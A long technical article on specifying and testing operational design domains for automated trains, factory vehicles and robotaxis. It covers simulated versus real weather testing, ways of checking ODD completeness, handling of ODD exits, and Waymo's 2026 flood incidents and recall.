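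Human judgement of simulated weather is no substitute for tests. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of images with artificial fog, one made with their own method and one with an older method. The participants found the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when the researchers used each kind of fog to prepare detectors for real fog, the results did not differ significantly, and the older fog had a slightly higher average score.

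### Does artificial weather predict performance in real weather?

Whether simulation is acceptable depends on the type of weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares image segmentation models' performance on digitally altered images with their performance on real scenes in bad weather. Across models, the average score over all alterations had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real scenes (1 is a perfect linear relationship). The correlation was 0.867 for snow alone but only 0.349 for fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

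*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also finds a strong link for snow and a weak one for fog. It uses the same alterations and collection of real images, so it adds little independent support.

Even for snow, a high correlation means only that models which do well in artificial snow also tend to do well in real snow. The correlation could be perfect even if every model scored 30 points lower in real snow. Artificial snow may therefore help a developer choose between networks, but it can't by itself show that the failure rate in real snow is below 1%.

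The fog in these comparisons is a pattern laid over a flat image, without regard to distance, so its poor result isn't very surprising. Mohamed and Huang's fog does depend on distance, but it also failed an important test. They trained detectors on up to 270,000 images, either clear or with artificial fog. In artificial fog, the detectors trained on clear images did noticeably worse than the others. On 1,140 real foggy images, the order was reversed:

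| Training images | Mean average precision in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Artificial fog, one density | 0.063 |
| Artificial fog, mixed densities | 0.059 |

A developer who tested only in artificial fog would have chosen the wrong detector, although all three scores in real fog are very low and differ little. The real images came from another region and another camera, which probably lowered the scores more than the fog did. A modest number of relevant real images helped far more here than a huge number of artificial ones. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy images, and no artificial ones, scored 0.255 on others from the same collection. Training on artificial fog first lowered this score slightly at the standard settings, and raised it by at most 0.012 after the researchers adjusted the settings.

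Some developers first calibrate artificial weather against real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted artificial rain and snow until selected visual properties fell within the range found in real bad weather. This calibration is a sensible minimum, but the paper warns that it checks only the appearance of the images, not whether models would rank the same in real weather.

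Artificial weather is therefore good enough for finding failures, because a developer can check whether each one could happen in reality. It is much weaker evidence that failures are rare. A safety case that relies on artificial fog also needs at least some encounters in real fog that the team has not used to train the detector or tune the simulation.

### Two test plans

The following plans use the example ODDs for the regional train and the indoor factory vehicle. A case is an encounter with an obstacle at the vehicle's stopping distance plus a small margin. Both plans use a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5% in each condition, to make them comparable. In practice, each vehicle's risk analysis would set its limit.

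| Condition | Train: range and distance | Train: cases and source | Factory vehicle: range | Factory vehicle: cases and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | Above 2,000 lux, 750 m | 2,400, dummies on a closed track | 300 to 5,000 lux | 2,400, dummies in the hall |
| Low light | Dusk to full darkness, 750 m | 2,400, closed track | 100 to 300 lux | 2,400, hall with dimmed lamps |
| Glare | Low sun and tunnel exits, 750 m | 2,400, closed track | Polished floor, open door 10 m away | 2,400, hall |
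| Rain by day | Up to 50 mm/h, 1,000 m | 2,400, real rain, with altered images for the heaviest | Outside the ODD | None |
| Rain at night | Up to 50 mm/h, 1,000 m | 2,400, as by day | Outside the ODD | None |
| Fog by day | Visibility 200 to 1,000 m, 100 m | 2,400 artificial, 300 in real fog | Steam or dust, visibility 30 m or more | 300, smoke machine in the hall |
| Fog at night | Visibility 200 to 1,000 m, 100 m | 2,400 artificial, 300 in real fog | Outside the ODD | None |
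| Dirty or damaged lens | Droplets, dust, scratches, 750 m | 2,400, treated lenses on a closed track | Dust, scratches | 2,400, treated lenses in the hall |

The train needs 19,800 cases, twice the factory vehicle's 9,900, but much more than twice the effort. At one minute per encounter, the factory team can stage all its cases in 165 hours, without computer simulation. Staging all the cases for the train's six conditions without fog takes 2,400 hours at ten minutes per approach. A rain machine can wet the lens but can't fill a kilometre of track with rain, so the train team has to wait for real rain or alter images.

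The distance in fog is short because the ODD limits the train to 40 km/h when visibility is below 1,000 metres. The ODD sets no such limit at night, and an ordinary camera is very unlikely to detect an unlit person at 750 metres. The railway would have to add another sensor or lower the speed at night before the test was worth running.

The 600 encounters in real fog take about 100 hours, which is feasible within a year or two. If the detector misses 2 of the 300 daytime encounters, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate in real daytime fog is below about 2%. The team can claim a rate below 1% only if the artificial fog passes both reality-gap checks. The safety case should give the two figures separately.

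In the factory, steam and dust need fewer test cases. At a visibility of 30 metres, a person 2 metres away keeps 82% of the original contrast, so these conditions should hardly affect the detector. The team can use the smaller test, which requires 300 cases with no failures, and investigate any failure.

Both teams should add a few dozen cases that cover every pair of conditions and camera faults. These cases are for finding failures and don't count towards the failure rates. The York grid is a good source of camera faults for both vehicles, because scratches, vibration and ageing electronics occur indoors as well as outdoors.

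The train's plan leaves out snow and rain above 50 mm/h because the ODD doesn't permit the train to run in them. It can omit deliberate attacks on the images as long as they are considered negligible in the risk analysis. The factory plan leaves out falling rain, natural fog, snow and darkness because the roof and lamps prevent them or the vehicle stops when they occur. It can also omit extreme temperatures, because the hall stays between 5 and 35 °C, and windscreen distortion, if the vehicle has no windscreen. Both are entries in the York grid that the train's plan has to keep.

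## How can anyone tell that the specification is complete?

Nobody can prove that an ODD lists every condition that matters, because the proof would have to cover conditions nobody has thought of. Teams can still search for gaps systematically, and they have a strong reason to, because a condition missing from the ODD produces no requirement, test or alarm.

Suppose a railway paints a stretch of rail white to keep it cool in summer. The example ODD for the regional train has no row for rail colour, so the developers never required the track detector to handle white rails and never tested it on them. On a clear day, a monitor that checks rainfall, visibility, light and speed finds every value in range. The train continues at 120 km/h with a detector that may no longer be detecting the track. Restrictive mode forbids any condition the ODD doesn't list, but the train can't apply that rule to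 white rails if nothing on board checks rail colour.

Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024), in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, call an inadequately defined ODD a major safety concern for the entire development, because the system requirements, the tests and the safety case all depend on it. Their approach, developed in safe.trAIn and demonstrated on a fully automated railway system, covers defining and maintaining an ODD. It also provides evidence for the ODD's "sufficient completeness and consistency", which is sensibly a weaker claim than full completeness.

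An ODD is consistent if its statements don't contradict one another. Completeness is harder to define, because developers choose what an ODD covers and may exclude a condition such as snow deliberately. An ODD can fail to cover conditions on the line because a range is too narrow or because an attribute is missing. If visibility sometimes drops below the 200-metre limit, the railway can see from the ODD that it needs another arrangement for those days. Missing attributes are more dangerous than narrow ranges, because the railway can't plan for white rails if the ODD has no attribute for them.

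### How safe.trAIn built and checked its ODD

According to Fraunhofer IKS, the project developed a taxonomy for driverless trains and an ODD for its own use case in five stages:

1. The team collected existing approaches from the car industry, structured descriptions of the railway and the requirements for the system.
2. It built a prototype ODD for an example use case.
3. It held workshops with groups of experts to find out what they needed from the ODD, and refined the prototype.
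4. It wrote a version of the ODD that software could interpret and used it for selected development tasks.
5. It kept revising the ODD, with regular feedback from representatives of the expert groups.

The workshops are useful because people in different jobs notice different omissions. A braking engineer will probably think of leaves on the rails, while a camera specialist will probably think of low sun. Experts from outside the project later revised the taxonomy when it became the starting point for DIN's rail specification. Their review is better evidence of completeness than another meeting of the original team would be, although people who start from an existing list can easily overlook what it leaves out.

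Fraunhofer IKS also developed software called the ODD Workbench, because no specialised tools existed when the project began. Engineers write the ODD as text, much like program code, and can track every version. They can divide it into layers, such as one for people and another for buildings. The software translates the labels on training images into ODD attributes and draws diagrams of where the labels and the ODD overlap. If the ODD permits heavy rain but no image has a matching label, the diagram shows a gap. The software cannot find a condition that is missing from both the ODD and the labels.

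Kreutz, Weiß and Trapp (2024) describe a more formal check in *Automatic Deduction of the Impact of Context Variability on System Safety Goals*. They model how a train's safety goals depend on its surroundings and how those surroundings may vary. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for inconsistencies. It can also check whether a train could operate safely in a particular place, which they demonstrate with map data.

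Such a solver could find the error in the example ODD for the regional train. That ODD allows 120 km/h at a visibility of 1,000 metres, but the detector would then find a person too late for the train to stop. White rails would again go unnoticed unless someone had included rail colour in the model.

Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, build similar checks into the life cycle that the railway standard EN 50126 prescribes. Engineers derive the ODD from a hazard analysis, then analyse which hazards can still occur inside it. They also compare the system with its parts, because if the train's ODD includes rain, every component must work in the same rain. Whenever design, manufacture or operation reveals a new hazard, the team returns to the hazard analysis. In one of their examples, from road vehicles,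 low sun blinds a sensor only at certain angles and only when it rains, so a team that considered sun and rain separately would miss the hazard.

Records of this work can show that a team consulted the right people, followed a recognised taxonomy and dealt with every comment, but not how many conditions the team missed. Two teams can roughly estimate that number by making their lists separately. Suppose one team lists 40 conditions, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 conditions, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant conditions, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. If both teams started from the same taxonomy, they probably missed some of the same conditions, which would make the number missing higher.

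The number of conditions also depends on the level of detail. "Poor visibility" could be listed as one condition or split into fog, smoke and blowing snow. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that engineers have no guidance on how detailed an ODD should be, and no established methods for modelling and analysing one in a form that suits safety engineering. An assessor therefore has no standard for judging whether a list is detailed enough.

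### Gaps that appear in testing and service

A missing attribute often shows up first as a group of failures that the listed attributes don't explain. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelties" for such data, which lie inside every stated range but belong outside the domain. Suppose a team spreads 2,400 clear-weather tests evenly along a 60-kilometre line and the detector fails 12 of them, 9 on the same two kilometres. An even spread would put 0.4 failures on that stretch. The weather, light and speed were the same there as elsewhere, so the team should visit the site, where it might find that the rails are white.

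Fraunhofer IKS describes an analysis in which a model that detects people performed worse in inner-city areas, and suggests that safety engineers could exclude such areas from the ODD. This would be awkward for a regional train, which usually has to reach a station in the middle of a city. Location might also be the wrong attribute to restrict. If the model has trouble with people who partly hide one another, it will also fail on a crowded village platform, and the ODD needs an attribute for crowding instead.

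Another of the institute's methods, PROWL, looks for objects that are missing from the ODD:

1. Engineers choose 5 to 10 example images for each type of object in the ODD, such as track.
2. A general-purpose vision model converts the examples into a list of typical features for that type.
3. For a new image, the program compares every pixel's features with those of each type, and marks the pixel as unknown if none is similar enough.
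4. A second program groups the unknown pixels into whole objects.

In test images, PROWL marked a car and a shopping trolley on the track as unknown. It also marked a small signal between the two tracks, because the list did not include that type of signal. This was a gap in the ODD, since the signal is ordinary equipment and a train that braked for every one would be useless. However, Fraunhofer IKS reports only qualitative results from the railway images, and had to insert objects artificially because real images of unusual obstacles were scarce. PROWL searches for unlisted objects, so it is not a general test for unlisted conditions such as vibration or slippery rails.

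Some gaps appear only after the train enters service. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define data drift as a significant change in the data compared with the training data, which leaves a model working in a domain where nobody has properly evaluated it. New station lamps or a different type of sleeper could cause such a change even if every listed attribute stays within its range.

Service records can also give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose engineers note ten unlisted conditions that each occurred exactly once in 2,000 runs. A standard statistical estimate divides the number of conditions seen once by the number of runs, which gives 10 / 2,000, so about one run in 200 will bring a condition that nobody has recorded. The estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so summer records are of little use for predicting winter conditions. It also counts only the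 conditions that engineers notice.

### Describing the line before the system

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, propose starting with the railway line instead of the automated system. They use Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins's idea of an operational domain model, which lists the potential hazards in a given area. According to *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a later paper from the same group at the University of York, an ODD specifies the hazards that a particular system can handle, while an operational domain model specifies those that any system is likely to meet in that environment.

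British train drivers, for example, need to be able to see a signal 4 to 8 seconds before they pass it. At 125 mph, that means recognising it from 220 to 440 metres away. An engineer can write this requirement for a line without knowing whether a person or a camera will be looking for the signals.

The York group mainly argues that railways are well structured and repeatable. Signals, stations and level crossings stay where they are, so a team can survey a line thoroughly and keep the record up to date, much as a driver learns a route. But *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* makes an exception for weather, lighting and stray obstacles, which is why fog matters so much for a driverless train.

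The paper's experiment doesn't test whether a list of hazards is complete. It used 25 simulated runs on one route in north-east England to predict the driver's next power or brake command. The inputs included speed and signals but not weather. When the train was cruising, a model that took account of the driving situation was right about 80% of the time, compared with 65–75% for a simpler one. This result supports using knowledge of the route.

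Hunter and colleagues also object that ODDs suffer from "state explosion". A developer using an ODD has to ask whether the system works in rain, in the dark, and in both together, whereas an operational domain model lists rain and darkness as separate entries. For 12 conditions that are either present or absent, the model needs 12 entries instead of 4,095 combinations. This comparison is unfair to ODDs, because an ODD written as ranges also needs only one row per attribute. With either list, the number of combinations becomes a problem in testing, because the system could still fail in rain at night even if the list has no separate entry for it.

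They also object to the phrase "specifically designed to function" in the definition of an ODD, because manufacturers assemble rolling stock largely from existing designs. Louhichi and Sassi's check of each component against the train's ODD resolves much of this difficulty. If an older camera housing leaks in heavy rain, the manufacturer has to replace it or lower the ODD's rainfall limit.

### What railway staff said

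Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight current and former railway professionals, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff, recruited through the British train drivers' union ASLEF. Interviewees stressed that driving a train is unlike driving a car, because the driver has to know the positions of signals and level crossings, and the entry speeds for stations, kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam, and a driver's first route typically takes 13 to 18 months.

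The interviewers also asked people about the strangest object they knew of on a track, a good way to find obstacles that a taxonomy leaves out. Other hazards are outside the driver's view. A union safety officer asked how often anyone checks a 120-year-old embankment that trains cross every day, referring to the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran over debris on the line. Hunter and colleagues consider detecting the debris early impractical there.

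This case shows a gap in the example ODD for the regional train, which limits rainfall measured as a one-minute average. A slope can give way after hours of rain, even if the rain has stopped by the time the train arrives. The railway would need an additional limit on accumulated rainfall, or staff to inspect the slopes. A better camera wouldn't help if the debris lay round a bend.

The same interviewee pointed out that closing a railway also creates risk, because people who can't take the train may drive instead. A developer who excludes fog from the ODD makes the train's safety case easier to argue but may put more people on foggy roads. Neither an ODD nor a list of hazards on the line includes this risk.

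Answers from eight people in one country can't settle how to write a specification, and the published questions didn't ask them to compare the two approaches. The answers do support looking for hazards well beyond the cab. This search is much easier for a factory vehicle, because an engineer can walk through the hall and talk to the staff. Those conversations should include the night shift, since cleaners may leave the floor wet after everyone else has gone home.

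### Why approval still needs a boundary for each system

A list of hazards on a line doesn't show which of them a particular train can handle. Thick fog belongs on the list for a foggy line whether a train has radar or only a camera, but the authority approving the train needs to know whether it may run in thick fog. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar et al., 2020) explains that an ODD restricts where an automated driving system is valid, and so limits what the safety case and the tests have to cover.

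The two descriptions are most useful together, because comparing them shows what the developer or the railway still has to do:

| Condition on the line | Train's example ODD | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| People at level crossings | Included | Developers write requirements and test the train |
| Fog with 150 m visibility | Excluded by the 200 m limit | The railway holds the train or runs it another way |
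| Snow | Excluded because it is unlisted | The railway stops the service, or developers add snow and test for it |
| White rails | No attribute | Developers add rail colour and collect images |
| Debris after hours of rain | No attribute for accumulated rain | The railway inspects slopes or restricts traffic |

Other researchers already use both descriptions. VVM (2023), a German project on automated driving, distinguishes the ODD from the "operational domain", its term for what the international standard ISO 34503 calls the "target operational domain". Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* recommends keeping separate views of the conditions that are possible, expected and currently supported. The York group's position has also changed. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), by the same three researchers, still used "operational domain model" as its name for an ODD. They carried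 out their 2025 study with Fraunhofer IKS and with support from Siemens Mobility, so the disagreement is mostly about where to start.

Shipping uses a third concept, the operational envelope, and in 2022 Tonk and Boussif asked whether it would suit autonomous railways better than an ODD. Louhichi and Sassi explain that an envelope combines the operating conditions with the operator control modes, because autonomous ships will always rely on both people and automation. For the regional train, an envelope might assign control to the automated system when visibility is at least 200 metres and to a remote operator when it is lower. The envelope would then cover foggy days that the train's ODD excludes, provided that the operator had a safe way to drive in fog.

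Louhichi and Sassi favour an "operational design condition", which adds the capabilities of the system and of the people involved to the ODD. They argue that a train can cause harm even inside its ODD if the system fails to perceive its surroundings or a person misunderstands the system. For example, a remote operator might wrongly assume that the train can detect a fallen tree at night. A team that analysed only weather and track hazards would probably miss that mistake, so it also has to study what operators believe the train can do.

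## What should happen when conditions leave the domain?

When conditions leave a system's ODD, which engineers call an ODD exit, the system has to detect the change and reach a safe state, usually by slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person. Good planning reduces the number of exits but can't prevent all of them, because fog can form on a line while a train is running.

### Three claims about a truck in snow

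Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out what a manufacturer has to show about an ODD exit. Their example is an automated truck that drives between logistics centres. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The manufacturer's main claim is that the truck doesn't cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, and three narrower claims support it:

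1. **Measure.** The truck correctly determines each ODD attribute, here the type of road and the amount of snowfall.
2. **Decide.** It compares these values with the permitted ones and recognises an exit.
3. **Respond.** A recognised exit triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the truck to a stable state such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

Loba and colleagues start from a general template that contains only the claims about measuring and deciding. They add the claim about responding when they adapt the template to the truck. Without that claim, the argument would also apply to a truck that recognises heavy snow and keeps driving.

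A sensor can measure conditions wrongly and report light snow when the snow is heavy. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often this happens in service. The truck has no record of these errors, though, so the operator would have to compare its readings with those from roadside weather stations. The road type can also be wrong, for example if roadworks divert traffic onto a minor road that the map doesn't show as part of the route.

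The decision can come too late even if the sensor is accurate. Suppose the regional train's monitor uses a one-minute average of visibility, and visibility falls steadily from 1,000 to 100 metres over one minute and then stays there. The average reaches the ODD's limit of 200 metres about 38 seconds after the actual visibility does. A train at 40 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. Averaging over a shorter period reduces the delay but can make the train stop and start repeatedly when visibility fluctuates around the limit. Engineers can reduce this problem by using two thresholds, so that the train stops at 200 metres but restarts only at 300.

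The response is difficult because it takes place outside the ODD. A truck that stops because of heavy snow has to brake on a snowy road with a partly blocked camera. Developers therefore have to test the manoeuvre in worse conditions than they allow for normal driving. Loba and colleagues propose recording how often a triggered manoeuvre reaches a stable state.

A train that enters a fog bank at 120 km/h also needs about 650 metres to slow to 40 km/h, using the braking values given earlier. A visibility sensor on the train measures only the air around it, so the train covers most of that distance in fog. Sensors beside the line could warn the train before it reaches the fog.

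If measurement, decision and response each succeed 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain fails in about one in seven exits from the domain.

### Monitoring the weather and monitoring the network's input

A train needs both a weather monitor and out-of-distribution detection. The weather monitor checks ODD attributes with instruments such as a rain gauge. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, for example by comparing the network's activations with those recorded during training.

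Out-of-distribution detection might flag images of white rails, a condition that weather instruments don't measure. It could also reveal a broken weather sensor, such as a frozen visibility meter that still reports 2,000 metres in thick fog.

Conversely, an image can resemble the network's training data even when the train is outside its ODD. If the developers trained the network on fog with visibility down to 150 metres as a safety margin, an image taken at 160 metres will resemble those it was trained on. The train must still respond, because the railway based its speed limits on visibility of at least 200 metres. Thin ice on the rails hardly changes the image but makes the train take much longer to stop.

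False alarms are the main practical problem with out-of-distribution detection. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Developers can set the detector to raise an alarm only after ten flagged images in a row, but a harmless new advertisement at a station may still cause that many.

The two monitors also call for different responses. If visibility falls below a limit, the railway can apply a speed it worked out in advance. If an image is unfamiliar, the railway doesn't know what is wrong, so it can only slow the train as a general precaution or have a person look.

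### A confidence score for valet parking

In their valet-parking study, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive the weather attributes from a hazard and then combine both sorts of information. While the car is driving, their software uses a Bayesian network to calculate how likely the car's obstacle detector is to work properly. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node influences another.

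They build the network from the fault tree in their hazard analysis. Each event becomes a node with a table of probabilities, which gives the chance of each outcome for every combination of causes. Experts fill in the tables at first, and simulation data can refine them later. Further nodes represent three other sources of uncertainty:

- *Data completeness* depends on how well the training data cover the situations that matter for safety.
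- *Model uncertainty* comes from a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The software processes the same image several times, randomly switches off different parts of the neural network each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.
- *Testing adequacy* depends on how closely the detector's outputs matched the correct answers in tests.

When the car observes rain, for example, the software sets the weather node to "rainy" and updates the other probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

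P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

Here q is the outcome of interest, such as "the detector works properly", and e is everything the car has observed. The result includes a variance as well as a mean, so it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the combination is useful. The table gives the probability that the detector works properly:

| Weather | Low model uncertainty | High model uncertainty |
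|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Suppose that in fog, the car's confidence is 0.90 when model uncertainty is low and 0.40 when it is high, and that uncertainty is high for half of all foggy images. If fog is the only information available, confidence is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. If repeated processing then shows low uncertainty for the current image, confidence rises to 0.90. If it shows high uncertainty, confidence falls to 0.40 and the car should probably stop.

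Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the simulator CARLA. They gave a simulated car a camera and a lidar, changed the weather with a script while the car drove, and calculated the confidence score from the weather, road type and speed. The demonstration shows that the software can produce a score during a drive. They report no accuracy figures, so it is unknown whether low scores coincide with missed pedestrians. They also don't specify a score at which the car should stop.

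Some of the inputs are doubtful as well. Their measure of data coverage divides the number of times relevant scenarios occur in the data set by the total number of samples. A data set with 100,000 copies of one relevant scene would get a perfect score, and adding useful images of other situations would lower that score. For an AND gate, they multiply the probabilities of the causes. This is correct only if the causes are independent, but fog can make the camera and the lidar fail together.

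Monte Carlo dropout can also fail to flag an error. A neural network can miss a pedestrian on every run, whichever parts the software switches off, and the outputs will then agree perfectly. The uncertainty score is therefore better suited to making a car more cautious than to letting it continue outside a fixed weather limit.

### Stopping is easier for some vehicles than for others

The right response depends on where the vehicle is and who else needs the space.

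| Vehicle | Usual response | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory vehicle | Stop at once | A short delay, perhaps a blocked aisle | It blocks an emergency exit |
| Regional train | Slow down, stop or switch to remote driving | Delays along the whole line | It stops in a tunnel, or the remote operator can't see either |
| Robotaxi | Pull over, or the company withdraws the fleet | Passengers have to find another way | It stops in a traffic lane |
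| Car with driver assistance | Warn the driver, who takes over | Very little | The driver reacts too late |

If a train stops between stations, its passengers may have to walk along the track, so it is usually better for the train to continue slowly to the next station if its sensors still work well enough for that speed.

Remote driving has two weaknesses in fog. The operator may see only the same grey camera image that the network could not handle, so the train also needs to send a radar or thermal image. Fog also affects many trains at once. If 20 trains need help at the same moment and two operators spend five minutes on each, the last two trains wait 45 minutes.

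Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem in December 2025. A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. In a statement quoted by InsideEVs, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

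In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE's *J3016* should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, the stable state that a vehicle must reach. This is sensible, because without a minimum, a company could count stopping in the middle of a junction as a successful response.

Driver assistance relies on a person to respond, but the system may still need to recognise that visibility is poor. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation (PE24031) into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance, covering about 2.4 million cars. It followed four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, where sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. The regulator set out to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. These two abilities correspond to the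 measuring and responding claims in the truck example.

### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

Waymo had described how it prepares for bad weather in October 2025. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) presents rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions that its cars already handle, and describes four steps for adding snow:

1. Study the different forms of snow and ice. The company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
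2. Design one system for all conditions, with heated, self-cleaning sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice.
3. Test it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.
4. Expand the service, with guidelines on when cars may operate in local conditions.

The cars also act as weather stations and share their measurements with the rest of the fleet in the same city. The account doesn't mention flooding.

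Waymo began service in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that an unoccupied car got stuck in high water there on 4 April and had to be rescued. On 20 April the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026), and floodwater swept another unoccupied car into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later. Neither incident injured anyone. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

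According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the second car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a 40 mph limit. The failure therefore came after detection, in the decision or the response. The filing doesn't give a cause, so it is unclear whether the software classified the water as shallow enough to cross or had no rule to stop when the classification was uncertain.

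On 20 April, the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim fix while it worked on a permanent remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude from the "approved scope of operation" more conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April, it decided to recall 3,791 automated driving systems of the fifth and sixth generations. Waymo owned every affected vehicle and estimated that all the recalled systems had the defect. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

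A narrower ODD helps only if the company knows in time that conditions are leaving it. During a storm in Atlanta on 20 May, an unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo doesn't rely only on these alerts, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the company's other internal triggers hadn't taken effect either. Hurt (2026) quotes a passenger in Atlanta who was surprised that her car couldn't sense the water ahead.

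Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio was still closed and reopened to passengers only in September, although Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) had reported that it was expected to reopen in mid-May. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists two changes: alerts that react faster to heavy rain, and software that is better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the route. It is unclear whether this software is the permanent remedy for the recall. CultureMap also reports that Waymo had withdrawn all 3,791 vehicles nationwide, but the filing describes only restrictions on where and when they could drive.

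Flooding caused trouble again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. Cars still stopped on flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers steered around it. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service and resumed it the next morning.

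On 23 November, Waymo withdrew its Bay Area fleet before the next storms arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company gave no return date and planned to resume service gradually as the weather improved. Waymo had also taken its cars off freeways in every state after California barred them from freeways there, but California's order followed incidents involving construction zones and emergency vehicles, not flooding.

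The car in San Antonio should have stopped but didn't, and some of the cars in San Francisco were in the way when they stopped. In shallow water, stopping is probably safer for passengers, but a stopped car can block an ambulance, and stopping isn't safe if the water is rising. Withdrawing the fleet early avoids both errors. Smith, quoted by Transport Topics, calls a pause responsible in the short term but argues that a robotaxi service can't shut down for bad weather in the long term, because the rest of the world has to keep functioning.

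### Why water depth is hard to measure from a car

A limit on water depth is easy to write into an ODD, and one of the sample ODDs in PAS 1883 includes one, but depth is much harder to measure from a moving car. At 40 mph, a car that reacts within a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 50 metres to stop. At that distance, the line of sight from a sensor two metres above the road meets the water at an angle of only about 2°. Calm water reflects roughly three-quarters of the light at this angle, so a camera mostly records reflections of the sky and buildings. It can detect the water but not whether it is 5 or 50 centimetres deep. Smooth water also reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the car.

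Slower cars can get closer to the water before they have to decide whether to enter it, which may be why the recall concerned higher-speed roads. A car that can't determine how deep the water is should treat it as too deep and stop or turn round while it still has room.

The alternative is to predict floods from other measurements, but none is reliable alone. Rainfall intensity is a poor guide because water collects over hours and runs downhill. The 112 mm recorded in San Antonio averages only 4.7 mm/h over the day, a rate that PAS 1883 classes as moderate rain. In San Francisco, city officials warned that exceptionally high tides could flood low-lying streets with little or no rain. Official alerts cover large areas and can come too late, as in Atlanta. Maps of low-lying roads show where water might collect but not when.

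A company could combine these sources with water-level gauges at places known to flood. Since the cars already share weather data, the company could also close a road to the whole fleet as soon as one car detects deep water there, which would protect every car except that first one.

The validation process that Waymo described for snow is also poorly suited to flooding. A test team can spend a winter in Michigan and find snow almost every day, whereas a flash flood may last an hour and nobody knows in advance which street it will cover. Smith expects Waymo to need much more driving, including supervised manual driving, to collect suitable data. Engineers could collect some of it sooner on closed courses by flooding a section of road to a known depth and recording what each sensor detects as the car approaches. They would have to repeat the test with muddy water, with flowing water and in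 the dark, since a detector that works on a clear, still pool might fail on a real flooded road at night.
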